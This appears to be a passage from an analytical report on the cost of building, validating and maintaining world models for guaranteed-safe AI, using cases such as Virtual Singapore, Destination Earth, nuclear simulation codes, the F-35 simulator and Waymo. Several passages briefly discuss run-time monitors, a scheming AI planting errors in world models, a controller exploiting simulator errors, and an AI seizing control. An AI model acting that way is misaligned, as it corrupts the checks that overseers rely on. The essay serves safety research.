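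Sometimes a theory can be tested more safely. A diver could inspect the bridge's foundations, for example, and compare them with what the foundations theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design for Scientist AI relies on this kind of inference. It requires that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so the system can use old data to judge new actions, which should reduce false rejections. But the same requirement would exclude many doomsday theories, in which the world starts to behave differently after an unprecedented event, and Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on keeping those theories. A designer who assumes that familiar laws will continue to hold can permit more novel actions, but loses that protection if the assumption is wrong.

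## What high-fidelity simulators and digital twins cost to build

Even if a guardrail compares several theories of the world, someone still has to write them. The battery's charging equation took one line, but an AI that ran a power grid or flew an aircraft would need something closer to the largest simulators that governments and companies have built. Public budgets and audits show roughly what some of these cost.

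Many high-fidelity simulators are *digital twins*. A digital twin simulates one particular physical system, and engineers keep the simulation up to date with data from that system. For example, a battery's digital twin describes the worn cells and present charge of that one battery, rather than batteries of its type in general as an ordinary simulator would.

### Five stages

Building a twin of the battery site would take five stages:

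1. Geometry and physics: engineers record what is on the site and how it is connected, and write equations for charging, heat and wear.
2. Data links: they connect meters and thermometers to the model, so that each prediction starts from the battery's actual state.
3. Calibration: they adjust the uncertain numbers until the model reproduces past readings. If the battery draws 10 MWh and its charge rises by 9.4 MWh, its efficiency on that occasion was 0.94.
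4. Validation: they compare the model's predictions with readings that they didn't use for calibration.
5. Upkeep: they repeat parts of this work as the cells age, the sensors drift and the owner replaces equipment.

The first four stages mostly involve construction costs, which the owner pays once. The owner keeps paying for upkeep and for the computers and people needed to run the twin.

### Singapore's map and its grid

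Virtual Singapore is a three-dimensional model of the whole city-state. According to the Singapore Land Authority's *Virtual Singapore*, the platform and the research behind it cost S$73 million over five years, an average of S$14.6 million a year. The Authority supplied the mapping data itself, so this figure may leave out the cost of the survey.

The model records what things are as well as where they are. IMDA (2016), the government's information technology agency, says data on roofs can support studies of solar power, and data on walls, vegetation and building use can support studies of noise, wind and heat. GovInsider's *Meet Virtual Singapore, the city's 3D digital twin* describes how the housing agency could use the model to weigh the costs and benefits of solar roofs before installing them.

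A map of this kind contains little physics. Predicting how wind moves between the towers requires a separate simulation that takes the buildings as input. A safety proof about drones would therefore need that simulation, along with evidence that its winds match the real ones.

Maps also go out of date. Singapore's first national survey took two years, and the city had changed by the time it was finished, according to ITPro's *Mapping an entire country*. The 2019 survey took eight months, including 41 days of data collection, and produced a map accurate to 10 cm. Bentley Systems, which supplied the software, says a conventional survey of the streets would have cost S$30 million and the government saved S$26 million. If the vendor's figures are right, a new street survey costs about S$4 million, or S$2 million a year when repeated every two years.

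That is cheap compared with the platform, but two years is a long time for a safety proof to rely on an old map. A delivery robot's route can change overnight if workers dig up the pavement.

Singapore is also building a digital twin of its electricity grid. The Energy Market Authority's *Leveraging Digital Solutions to Future-Proof Singapore's Energy Grid* describes a research project that began in 2021, with one model of the equipment and another of the network. An AI that controlled many batteries would probably need both, because the batteries could together overload a shared cable even if each stayed below its own charging limit. A three-dimensional map can't show how much current that cable will carry.

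### A model of the Earth's weather

The European Union's Destination Earth has to model physics on a much larger scale. Its first two twins cover extreme weather and adaptation to climate change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) builds the twins and the software that runs them. The European Space Agency (ESA) provides the platform for users, and EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, provides the data store.

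The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2023) 1862* (2025) puts the budget for the second phase of Destination Earth at €198.4 million over about two years, or roughly €99 million a year. The first phase probably had a smaller budget. According to the European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme*, the fund's climate-related commitments came to €145.7 million in 2021 and 2022 together, mainly for Destination Earth.

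Construction and upkeep are hard to separate in Destination Earth, because much of the second phase goes into a second version of what the first phase built. ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* says the third phase will run until June 2028. More than 100 partner organisations have taken part.

The budgets probably understate the cost of building the same system from scratch, because the data store combines archives that European agencies already held and the twins run on supercomputers owned by a separate European body. But a verifier wouldn't need everything the project pays for. Agence Europe reports that ESA received €47.9 million for the second phase, about a quarter of that phase's budget, and ESA's main job is the platform that helps people use the results.

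Destination Earth predicts weather and climate and some of their effects on society. Its second version only begins to add earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and tsunamis. An AI that managed flood defences could use Destination Earth's rainfall forecasts, but someone would have to build another model of the gates and pumps to predict the effects of the AI's orders.

### Simulations that help certify nuclear weapons

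The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and now relies partly on simulation to judge whether its ageing weapons would still work. Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated Codes* describes software that predicts how weapons and their parts respond to heat, airflow and mechanical stress. According to *ASC Code Strategy*, a planning document for the programme, the codes must support credible simulations for certifying weapons. Using a simulator's predictions to approve something dangerous is much closer to a verifier's job than city planning is.

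*Advanced Simulation and Computing Campaign*, a US budget document, breaks down the spending for 2009:

| Part of the programme | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation codes | $138.9 million | 25% |
| Physics and engineering models | $49.3 million | 9% |
| Verification and validation | $50.2 million | 9% |
| Computing systems and their software | $156.7 million | 28% |
| Running the facilities and supporting users | $161.0 million | 29% |
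| Total | $556.1 million | 100% |

The programme was more than a decade old by then, but a quarter of the money still went on codes. More than half went on computers and keeping them running. The programme spent 36 cents on verification and validation for each dollar it spent on codes, which understates the full cost because other parts of the weapons budget pay for many of the experiments that supply the data.

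The programme still costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For the Livermore laboratory alone, the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026) lists $297.4 million, then $238.2 million, and then $233.3 million in the request for 2027. The department's *Weapons Activities* lists a 2027 request of $27.4 billion for all weapons work, which employs about 60,000 people. Livermore's simulation budget is 0.9% of that total. If the other two weapons laboratories each spent as much, simulation would account for about 2.6%.

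So an enormous operation can pay for some of the world's most expensive simulations with a small part of its budget. Even then, the codes cover only the physics of the weapons and their surroundings, and don't predict what the people who guard or command the weapons will do.

### A fighter simulator that was six years late

A simulator that is finished late can cost more than one that is expensive to build. The Joint Simulation Environment reproduces air combat for the F-35 fighter. It runs the aircraft's own software together with models of other weapons and enemy defences, so pilots can fly scenarios too complex to stage in the open air. The Pentagon needed results from 64 trials in this simulator before it could formally approve full-rate production.

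Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* gives 2017 as the original date for the simulator. In August 2020 the F-35 programme office found that the simulator didn't fully represent the aircraft, according to a yearly audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reports that the previous year's audit had listed 32 faults that engineers had to fix before the trials, and that six remained in February 2023. In a typical fault, the display lost track of certain missiles.

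The programme found these faults during validation, so a model that looked finished still needed years of work. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that pilots completed the trials in September 2023 and attributes the delays to both the pandemic and technical problems.

The Pentagon kept buying aircraft while it waited. Manufacturers had delivered over 900 by then, and GAO warned that fixing any newly discovered problems would cost more after production than before. A guaranteed-safe design doesn't allow this shortcut, because the AI can't act until the verifier has a model to check it against.

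Estimates of the penalty based only on construction budgets leave out the value lost to delay. At the 5.33% discount rate in Dalrymple's model, a system that would otherwise deliver the same value every year forever loses 27% of its total value if it starts six years late. Few simulator budgets would be as large a share of a big operation's value. Air combat is an unusually hard case because the model has to include opponents who react, and a grid model might be ready much sooner.

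The F-35 simulator didn't replace real flights, either. According to the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*, the complete assessment of the aircraft combines the simulator's results with open-air tests.

### Waymo's learned simulator

Machine learning may remove much of the work of building a simulator. Waymo (2026), a self-driving car company, adapted a simulator from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar readings (distances measured with lasers) as well as camera images.

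Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or send the simulated car down a different route. They can also create events that the company's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Older simulators that rebuild a scene from recordings break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. The learned model fills in whatever the cameras missed, so nobody has to draw the street or write equations for it.

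Waymo credits 18 people with the main research, engineering and evaluation. That would be a small team for a simulator of such range, though the count leaves out the people and computers behind Genie 3. The announcement includes no cost or measure of how often the model's predictions match what really happens.

The missing accuracy figures matter more for a safety proof. Black-box simulators like this one are near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. Waymo's engineers can use it to check how the car would respond to an elephant. But a bound on the probability of harm also depends on how often elephants appear and how they move, and the generated scenes aren't evidence of either.

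The company also uses the simulator to check whether a car that gave way could safely have driven more confidently. Engineers could find false rejections this way if the simulated drivers react as real ones would.

Running such a simulator on a large scale could be expensive. Suppose the specification allows one serious accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets this limit, a simulated car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a serious accident, which takes 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour. If each hour of simulation cost £1, the test would cost £10 million, and the company would have to repeat it whenever it changed the driving software.

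Concentrating on dangerous situations would take far fewer miles, but it would require knowing how common each situation is. Waymo has a more efficient version for long scenes, which are harder to compute and to keep stable.

### The same twin in a large and a small operation

Whether a twin is affordable depends mostly on the size of the operation that uses it. A twin that cost £50 million to build and £10 million a year to run and maintain would cost £100 million over a useful life of five years, or £20 million a year. These figures are invented, but the yearly total is in the range of the real cases. That £20 million is 2% of the value of a £1 billion operation and 20% of the value of a £100 million one. The grid battery described at the start, which earned £1 million a year, would need a far cheaper model.

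If the twin lasted ten years, construction would cost £5 million a year instead of £10 million, and the annual total would fall to £15 million. A longer life can't bring the total below the £10 million a year for running and upkeep.

The owner also has to compare the twin's £20 million cost with what the AI adds. If a checked AI improves on present methods by 5%, the £1 billion operation gains £50 million a year and keeps £30 million after paying for the twin. The £100 million operation gains only £5 million, which leaves it £15 million worse off than with its present methods. An operation would need to be worth £400 million to break even.

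These percentages overstate the penalty for an owner who would have built a simulator anyway. Waymo, for example, would need one to develop and test its cars even without formal proofs. If the owner of the £1 billion operation would have spent £12 million a year on a simulator for ordinary testing, the guarantee adds only the other £8 million, or 0.8%.

### Sharing a model between sites

Suppose £40 million of the construction cost pays for equations and software that any similar site could use, and the other £10 million pays for surveys, sensors and calibration at one site. Of the £10 million a year for running and upkeep, £4 million is shared and £6 million is local. Over five years, the shared part costs £12 million a year and the local part £8 million a year at each site. With n sites,

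yearly cost per site = £12 million ÷ n + £8 million

| Sites | Yearly cost per site | Share of a £100 million operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.0 million | 20% |
| 2 | £14.0 million | 14% |
| 10 | £9.2 million | 9.2% |
| 100 | £8.1 million | 8.1% |

Sharing the model between ten sites more than halves the cost, and most of what remains is local work. Going from ten sites to twenty would save each site another £0.6 million a year, while halving the local cost would save it £4 million. At that point, cheaper surveys and automatic calibration would be worth more than finding more customers for the software.

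Several AI systems at one site can also share the twin. If a grid operator used the same model for four systems, such as those that dispatch batteries and schedule repairs, the cost per system would be a quarter of the total. This works only if the model includes what each system needs. A twin that leaves out equipment wear would work for dispatching batteries for a while but would be no use for planning repairs.

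Existing simulators spread their costs in these ways. The US Air Force intends to build on the F-35 simulator for the F-22 and other aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force Joint Simulation Environment for F-35A, F-22, Other Platforms*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* describes plans to install it at all Air Force F-35 bases, and reduced versions are already on aircraft carriers. This reuse is mainly for training. To prove something about an F-22 with the simulator, engineers would first have to model the F-22 and repeat the validation.

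### Too low for a proof, or too high?

Most of these simulators help people plan or practise, which requires less of a model than a safety proof does. If a model of Singapore overstates the sunlight on a roof by 10%, the housing agency gets slightly less solar power than it expected. The same error in the model's estimate of the battery's efficiency could let the charge exceed its limit. A proof also needs error bounds for every situation the specification covers, which a planner can do without.

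Simulator errors also matter less in training because pilots have no reason to look for them. An airline's full-flight simulator, a moving copy of the cockpit, has to respond much as the real aircraft would during the manoeuvres that pilots practise. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the highest return might well find manoeuvres where the simulator's equations fail.

A proof with the same scope as a planning or training tool would therefore probably cost at least as much as the tool. The two simulators that supported formal approval decisions were the nuclear codes, which cost over half a billion dollars in a year, and the F-35 simulator, which was six years late. With only two cases, both from weapons programmes, we can't tell how much of the expense and delay came from the need for trustworthy results and how much from the difficulty of the subjects.

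But a proof may not need the same scope. Jansen and colleagues could ignore the dots in Pac-Man when they computed their shield, and the battery's model doesn't need to include the building next door. Planners want a model they can use for many questions, and trainers want realistic images, but a verifier needs only enough detail to check one specification. The model behind a safety guarantee could therefore cost a small fraction of what a general-purpose twin does if the system is narrow, though it's hard to know what to leave out when an AI can affect almost anything.

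AI labour should also make simulators cheaper to build. ECMWF has developed machine-learning components for the land, ocean, sea ice, waves and hydrology in Destination Earth. These can make a model cheaper to run, but an audited equation is easier to trust than a network trained to imitate it, so some of the savings may be spent on validation.

The nuclear programme's budget suggests a limit to the savings from cheaper labour. Codes, physics models, and verification and validation made up 43% of its spending in 2009. If all of that were labour, and AI made it ten times cheaper, the total would fall by 39%, from $556 million to $342 million. Further savings would have to come from computing. A given calculation gets cheaper each year, but scientists who want more accurate results tend to run larger ones.

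## Validating a world model and keeping it accurate

An expensive simulator can still be wrong, and a safety guarantee that relies on it can then fail in the real world. Engineers have to measure how often the simulator's predictions are wrong, and keep checking them for as long as the AI is in use.

The Perseverance rover's landing on Mars shows how much a proof can leave out. Engineers used a formal tool to verify that bugs in the lander's code wouldn't make its software fail. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that the verification didn't cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Flawless software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

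### How rare model errors have to be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its safety specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world,

probability of meeting the specification ≥ (1 − ε)^n

A battery controller that acts once an hour takes 10,000 steps in about 14 months. The table shows how rare errors have to be over that time, and how many independent error-free trials would establish each error rate ε with 95% confidence (about 3 ÷ ε).

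| Highest error rate per step | Guarantee over 10,000 steps | Trials needed | Time with one battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 3 million | 342 years |

A hundred identical batteries could finish the longest test in 3.4 years, but only if their errors had no shared cause, such as a heatwave.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because many model errors are harmless. For example, if the battery charges less than the model predicts, the owner loses a little money but the charge stays below its ceiling.

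### Getting by with fewer trials

Testing a battery for 342 years is impractical, but known physics makes some of that testing unnecessary. A battery can't store more energy than it draws, so its charging efficiency is never above 1. In the earlier example, the safeguard used a measured upper limit of 0.99 and let the battery draw 10.1 MWh. With a limit of 1, it would allow 10 MWh. The owner would buy 1% less energy, but the limit on the purchase would no longer depend on any measurement of efficiency.

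The safeguard still needs an accurate reading of the present charge. Conservation of energy also doesn't help with the lower limit, since a worn battery could waste much of the energy it releases. Engineers have to measure those losses.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too.

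Redundancy can also reduce the number of trials needed. If two independent parts each fail at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Suppose a safeguard uses two models of the battery and blocks an action if either one predicts harm. If the models' errors are independent and each model misses a danger at most once in 1,000 steps, both miss it at most once in a million. About 3,700 error-free trials of each model would establish this limit with 95% confidence, compared with 3 million trials for a single model held to the same limit.

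The saving depends on the two models' errors being independent, which is hard to establish. If even 1% of one model's errors share a cause with an error in the other, both will be wrong about once in 100,000 steps, ten times the target rate. Using two models also blocks more safe actions. If each independently rejects 2% of them, the pair rejects almost 4%.

A run-time monitor can also reduce the amount of testing needed. It compares the model's predictions with sensor readings and hands control to a backup when they diverge. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps and the monitor catches 99% of those errors in time, only one step in a million has an error that isn't caught in time. To establish each rate with 95% confidence, engineers could test the model in 30,000 trials and the monitor on 300 deliberately introduced faults. However, those faults have to resemble the ones that will occur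 in use, and engineers can't introduce a fault they haven't thought of.

### How engineers validate a model

NASA's standard for models that support critical decisions defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses (NASA, 2024). A battery model could therefore be valid for forecasting revenue but too inaccurate for a safety proof.

NASA (2026) explains in a companion handbook how to apply the standard. For the battery, the main steps would be:

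1. Engineers write down what the model is for and how accurate it has to be.
2. They verify that the code correctly implements the equations, and measure its numerical errors.
3. They compare the model's predictions with measurements, starting with single components such as one cell.
4. They record the *domain of validation*, the range of inputs for which predictions and measurements agree well enough.
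5. They release the model with a list of permitted uses and limits.

The handbook warns against comparing predictions with measurements before verifying the code. Engineers might blame the equations for a programming mistake, or accept a model that works only in the cases they tried, and then have to repeat the work.

Validating a model for only a narrow range of conditions can impose a large penalty. Suppose engineers have validated the battery's model only up to 30°C, and the battery earns a fifth of its income in hotter hours. If it has to stay idle above 30°C, it loses 20% of its income, even if charging would have been safe. A summer of supervised tests might remove most of that loss.

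NASA's handbook notes that adding detail to a model increases cost and complexity and can distract from the purpose of the analysis. Engineers also often accept a larger numerical error so that a model runs fast enough, and they have to count the extra error as uncertainty. A safeguard that must respond within milliseconds may therefore need a wider margin than one that has a minute to run, which would make it block more safe actions.

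Some common practices are inadequate for a proof. Under the standard, engineers may adjust a model's results by a *model uncertainty factor*, which they base on past experience rather than data. Raising every predicted increase in charge by 10% would be sensible for many purposes, but it would not guarantee that the true error is below 10%.

Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* counts 43 mandatory requirements in the standard and describes a scale of evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, the highest level requires all of a model's outputs to agree well with data from the real system across its full operation. This level is difficult to reach when the AI's value comes from running the system in new ways, because nobody has data on those yet.

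Meeting such a standard doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate. NASA's software engineering handbook says that several requirements in an older edition called only for documentation, so a team that had done nothing could comply by saying so. Such documentation is useful to a human reviewer, but a verifier needs a numerical limit on the model's error. ASME V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices, adapts several of NASA's concepts.

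These standards don't specify what validation costs. Verification and validation took 9% of the American nuclear simulation budget, excluding many of the experiments. The share could be much higher for a battery modeled by a one-line equation, which costs almost nothing to write but takes a year to test in every season.

### When a learned controller leaves the simulator

Engineers often train a controller in a simulator, where mistakes do no physical damage, and then use it on a real machine. Errors in the simulator can reduce the total reward the controller earns on that machine, or mean that its safety proof doesn't hold there.

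An approximate simulator can be good enough to train a robot that beats some people at table tennis. According to Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Google DeepMind trained its table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. DeepMind reported in 2024 that the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the most advanced players.

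These results show that the approximation was good enough to play fairly well. A safety proof would also need a limit on how far the real ball can stray from its simulated path. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound and suggests using a run-time monitor to compensate.

The gap between simulation and reality also makes penalties measured in simulation uncertain. Suppose an unchecked battery controller earns £1.00 million in a simulator and a checked one earns £0.94 million, a penalty of 6%. The real results could differ in several ways:

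| What happens on the real battery | Unchecked | Checked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 10% less | £0.90 million | £0.846 million | 6% |
| The unchecked controller had exploited an error in the simulator | £0.95 million | £0.94 million | 1% |
| Engineers have to widen the safety margin | £1.00 million | £0.85 million | 15% |

Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft simulations, which assumed a perfect model, left out any such gap.

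### World models drafted by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as *probabilistic programs*, which are computer programs that calculate with probabilities as well as fixed numbers. For the battery, the work could go like this:

1. Engineers give the language model manuals, wiring diagrams and past readings.
2. It drafts a program that predicts charge, heat and wear, with a range for each uncertain number.
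3. Other software fits those numbers to the readings and looks for cases that the program predicts badly.
4. The language model revises the program.
5. Experts read the final version line by line and test it on new data.

An expert can read such a program, unlike the weights of a black-box simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making it accurate. Ammann cites WorldCoder, an agent that writes its world model as code, as early evidence that AI can do this kind of work. She doesn't want to automate the work completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could put errors into the model, and every later proof would inherit them.

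A small trusted checker can reject every invalid proof, but no such checker exists for world models. A wrong model can lead to a valid proof that a dangerous action is safe. Only measurements and expert judgement can reveal the model's error, and both are slow.

Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann estimates how much expert time AI drafting would save. Suppose a model takes experts 1,000 hours to write, 300 to audit and 700 to test on the real equipment. Even if AI did all the writing without any expert time, the total would fall only by half, from 2,000 hours to 1,000. The calendar time might hardly change, because testing how the battery behaves in hot weather has to wait until summer.

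Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA describes a similar bottleneck. As AI does more of the proof work, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. The programme therefore funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. If these tools work, they could reduce the 300 hours in the example, but not the 700.

AI can also build a faster imitation of a simulator. NASA's handbook warns that such an imitation inherits the original's assumptions and adds limitations of its own. The handbook advises engineers to evaluate AI models much as they would other models, while allowing for the extra risks AI models create.

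### Keeping the model accurate after deployment

A model can become wrong without anyone changing it. The battery's specification limits the charge to 90% of capacity, which the model treats as 90 MWh. If the cells lose 2% of their capacity each year, after three years 90 MWh is 95.6% of what they can hold. The proof that the charge never exceeds 90 MWh is still correct, but charging the battery to 90 MWh now breaks the 90% limit that the owner cares about.

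The owner can measure the capacity regularly and, after each test, lower the ceiling by the loss expected before the next one. If each test takes the battery out of service for a day, and income is proportional to usable capacity, the penalty in the first year is:

| Tests | Lost to the lower ceiling | Lost to testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Every three months | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
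| Every month | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Testing every three months is cheapest here. A battery that aged faster would justify more frequent tests, and a sensor that measured capacity during normal operation would remove most of the loss.

A run-time monitor could catch unexpected changes between tests, but false alarms also have a cost. If the monitor checked the battery every hour and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, there would be about nine false alarms a year. If each one stopped the battery for a day, the owner would lose another 2.4% of the income.

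Drift is harder to predict when people react to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles among cautious drivers would then be weak evidence that the next million will be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so testing before deployment can't reveal everything the model will have to cover.

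NASA's standard requires teams to re-establish their records whenever the real system or the model changes. For a guaranteed-safe system, this can mean testing the model again and repeating the proofs that depend on it. AI may make the proofs much easier to repeat, but testing the model still requires measurements.

### Missing data, people and machines

Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats won't be possible in the near term, however carefully people work. His example is a DNA-making machine that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He says that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

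Even a perfect set of equations would need data about the starting state, which Dickson says is often the most difficult and expensive part of modelling. He points to a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Other threats also involve people, who are hard to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, for example, engineers would have to model readers they can't identify in advance.

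He also doubts that AI will help in time. He accepts that it can help with proofs, but expects that only an AI far more capable than human experts could make a big difference to modelling, and by then the danger would already have arrived. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, as the verification of xv6 showed, but that doesn't settle whether he is right about modelling.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer with a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser still needs to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. He thinks this would require intensive and continuous inspection. Ammann replies that cryptography could link a proof to a particular system, and that tamper-resistant hardware could make the link trustworthy. This might be cheaper than constant inspections, but someone would have to build and install the hardware.

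Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time analysing the threats directly.

### Which replies address the cost

Proponents reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can allow some probability of harm, so nobody has to prove that the failure rate is zero. Ammann adds that a model can be *sound* without being precise. For example, it might show only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be enough for safety and doesn't require complete data about the starting state.

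This is a good answer to the claim that guarantees are impossible, but it strengthens the cost objection, because a less precise model causes more false rejections. Ammann's own example is a check on whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check avoids simulating a whole body, but it would reject some helpful gene therapies. It also covers only one way DNA can be harmful.

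Steve Omohundro says in the discussion below Ammann's reply that his proposal for DNA machines was simpler still. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. The machine would then need no model of the human body, but a researcher with a new, harmless sequence would have to wait for the board.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from a car's path and might run into it at 3 m/s. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² without delay, it must drive at 5.3 m/s (about 12 miles an hour) or less to be sure of either stopping or getting past in time, ignoring its length. A car that passed every pedestrian at that speed would be safe but slow. Assuming that people rarely run into the road would let it go faster, but someone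 would then have to show how rarely they do.

Hatfield-Dodds, who also took part in the discussion, doubts that useful bounds of this kind are feasible. He supports run-time monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But a guarantee can cover the model and the monitor together, as in the calculation with 300 introduced faults. Such a guarantee rests partly on tests of the monitor, and buyers should know this.

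Another reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence against the charge that guaranteed-safe AI is uniquely unrealistic, but it does not reduce the penalty, because writing down and testing those assumptions is work that less careful developers skip.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seize control only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. They conclude that if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's model might exist only in weights that nobody can interpret, and turning it into something people can audit could be very expensive. A plan also needs to work along only one path, whereas a proof has to cover everything the AI might be permitted to do. Even an AI with a poor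 model can cause harm by accident.

The replies that do address cost are more practical. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit, verified software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Omohundro answers that the AI can use any computation to find a solution, since only the solution needs a proof. This keeps the benefits of machine learning wherever someone can write the model and the specification. Using AI to draft them and reusing existing models would lower the cost of writing them, but local measurements would still be needed.

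Ammann also limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots. This keeps the modelling affordable but leaves other uses of AI without a guarantee. One reader asked her what fraction of economically valuable work such AI could do if people used it only for tasks they could formally verify. The smaller that fraction is, the larger the overall penalty, even if the models become cheap.
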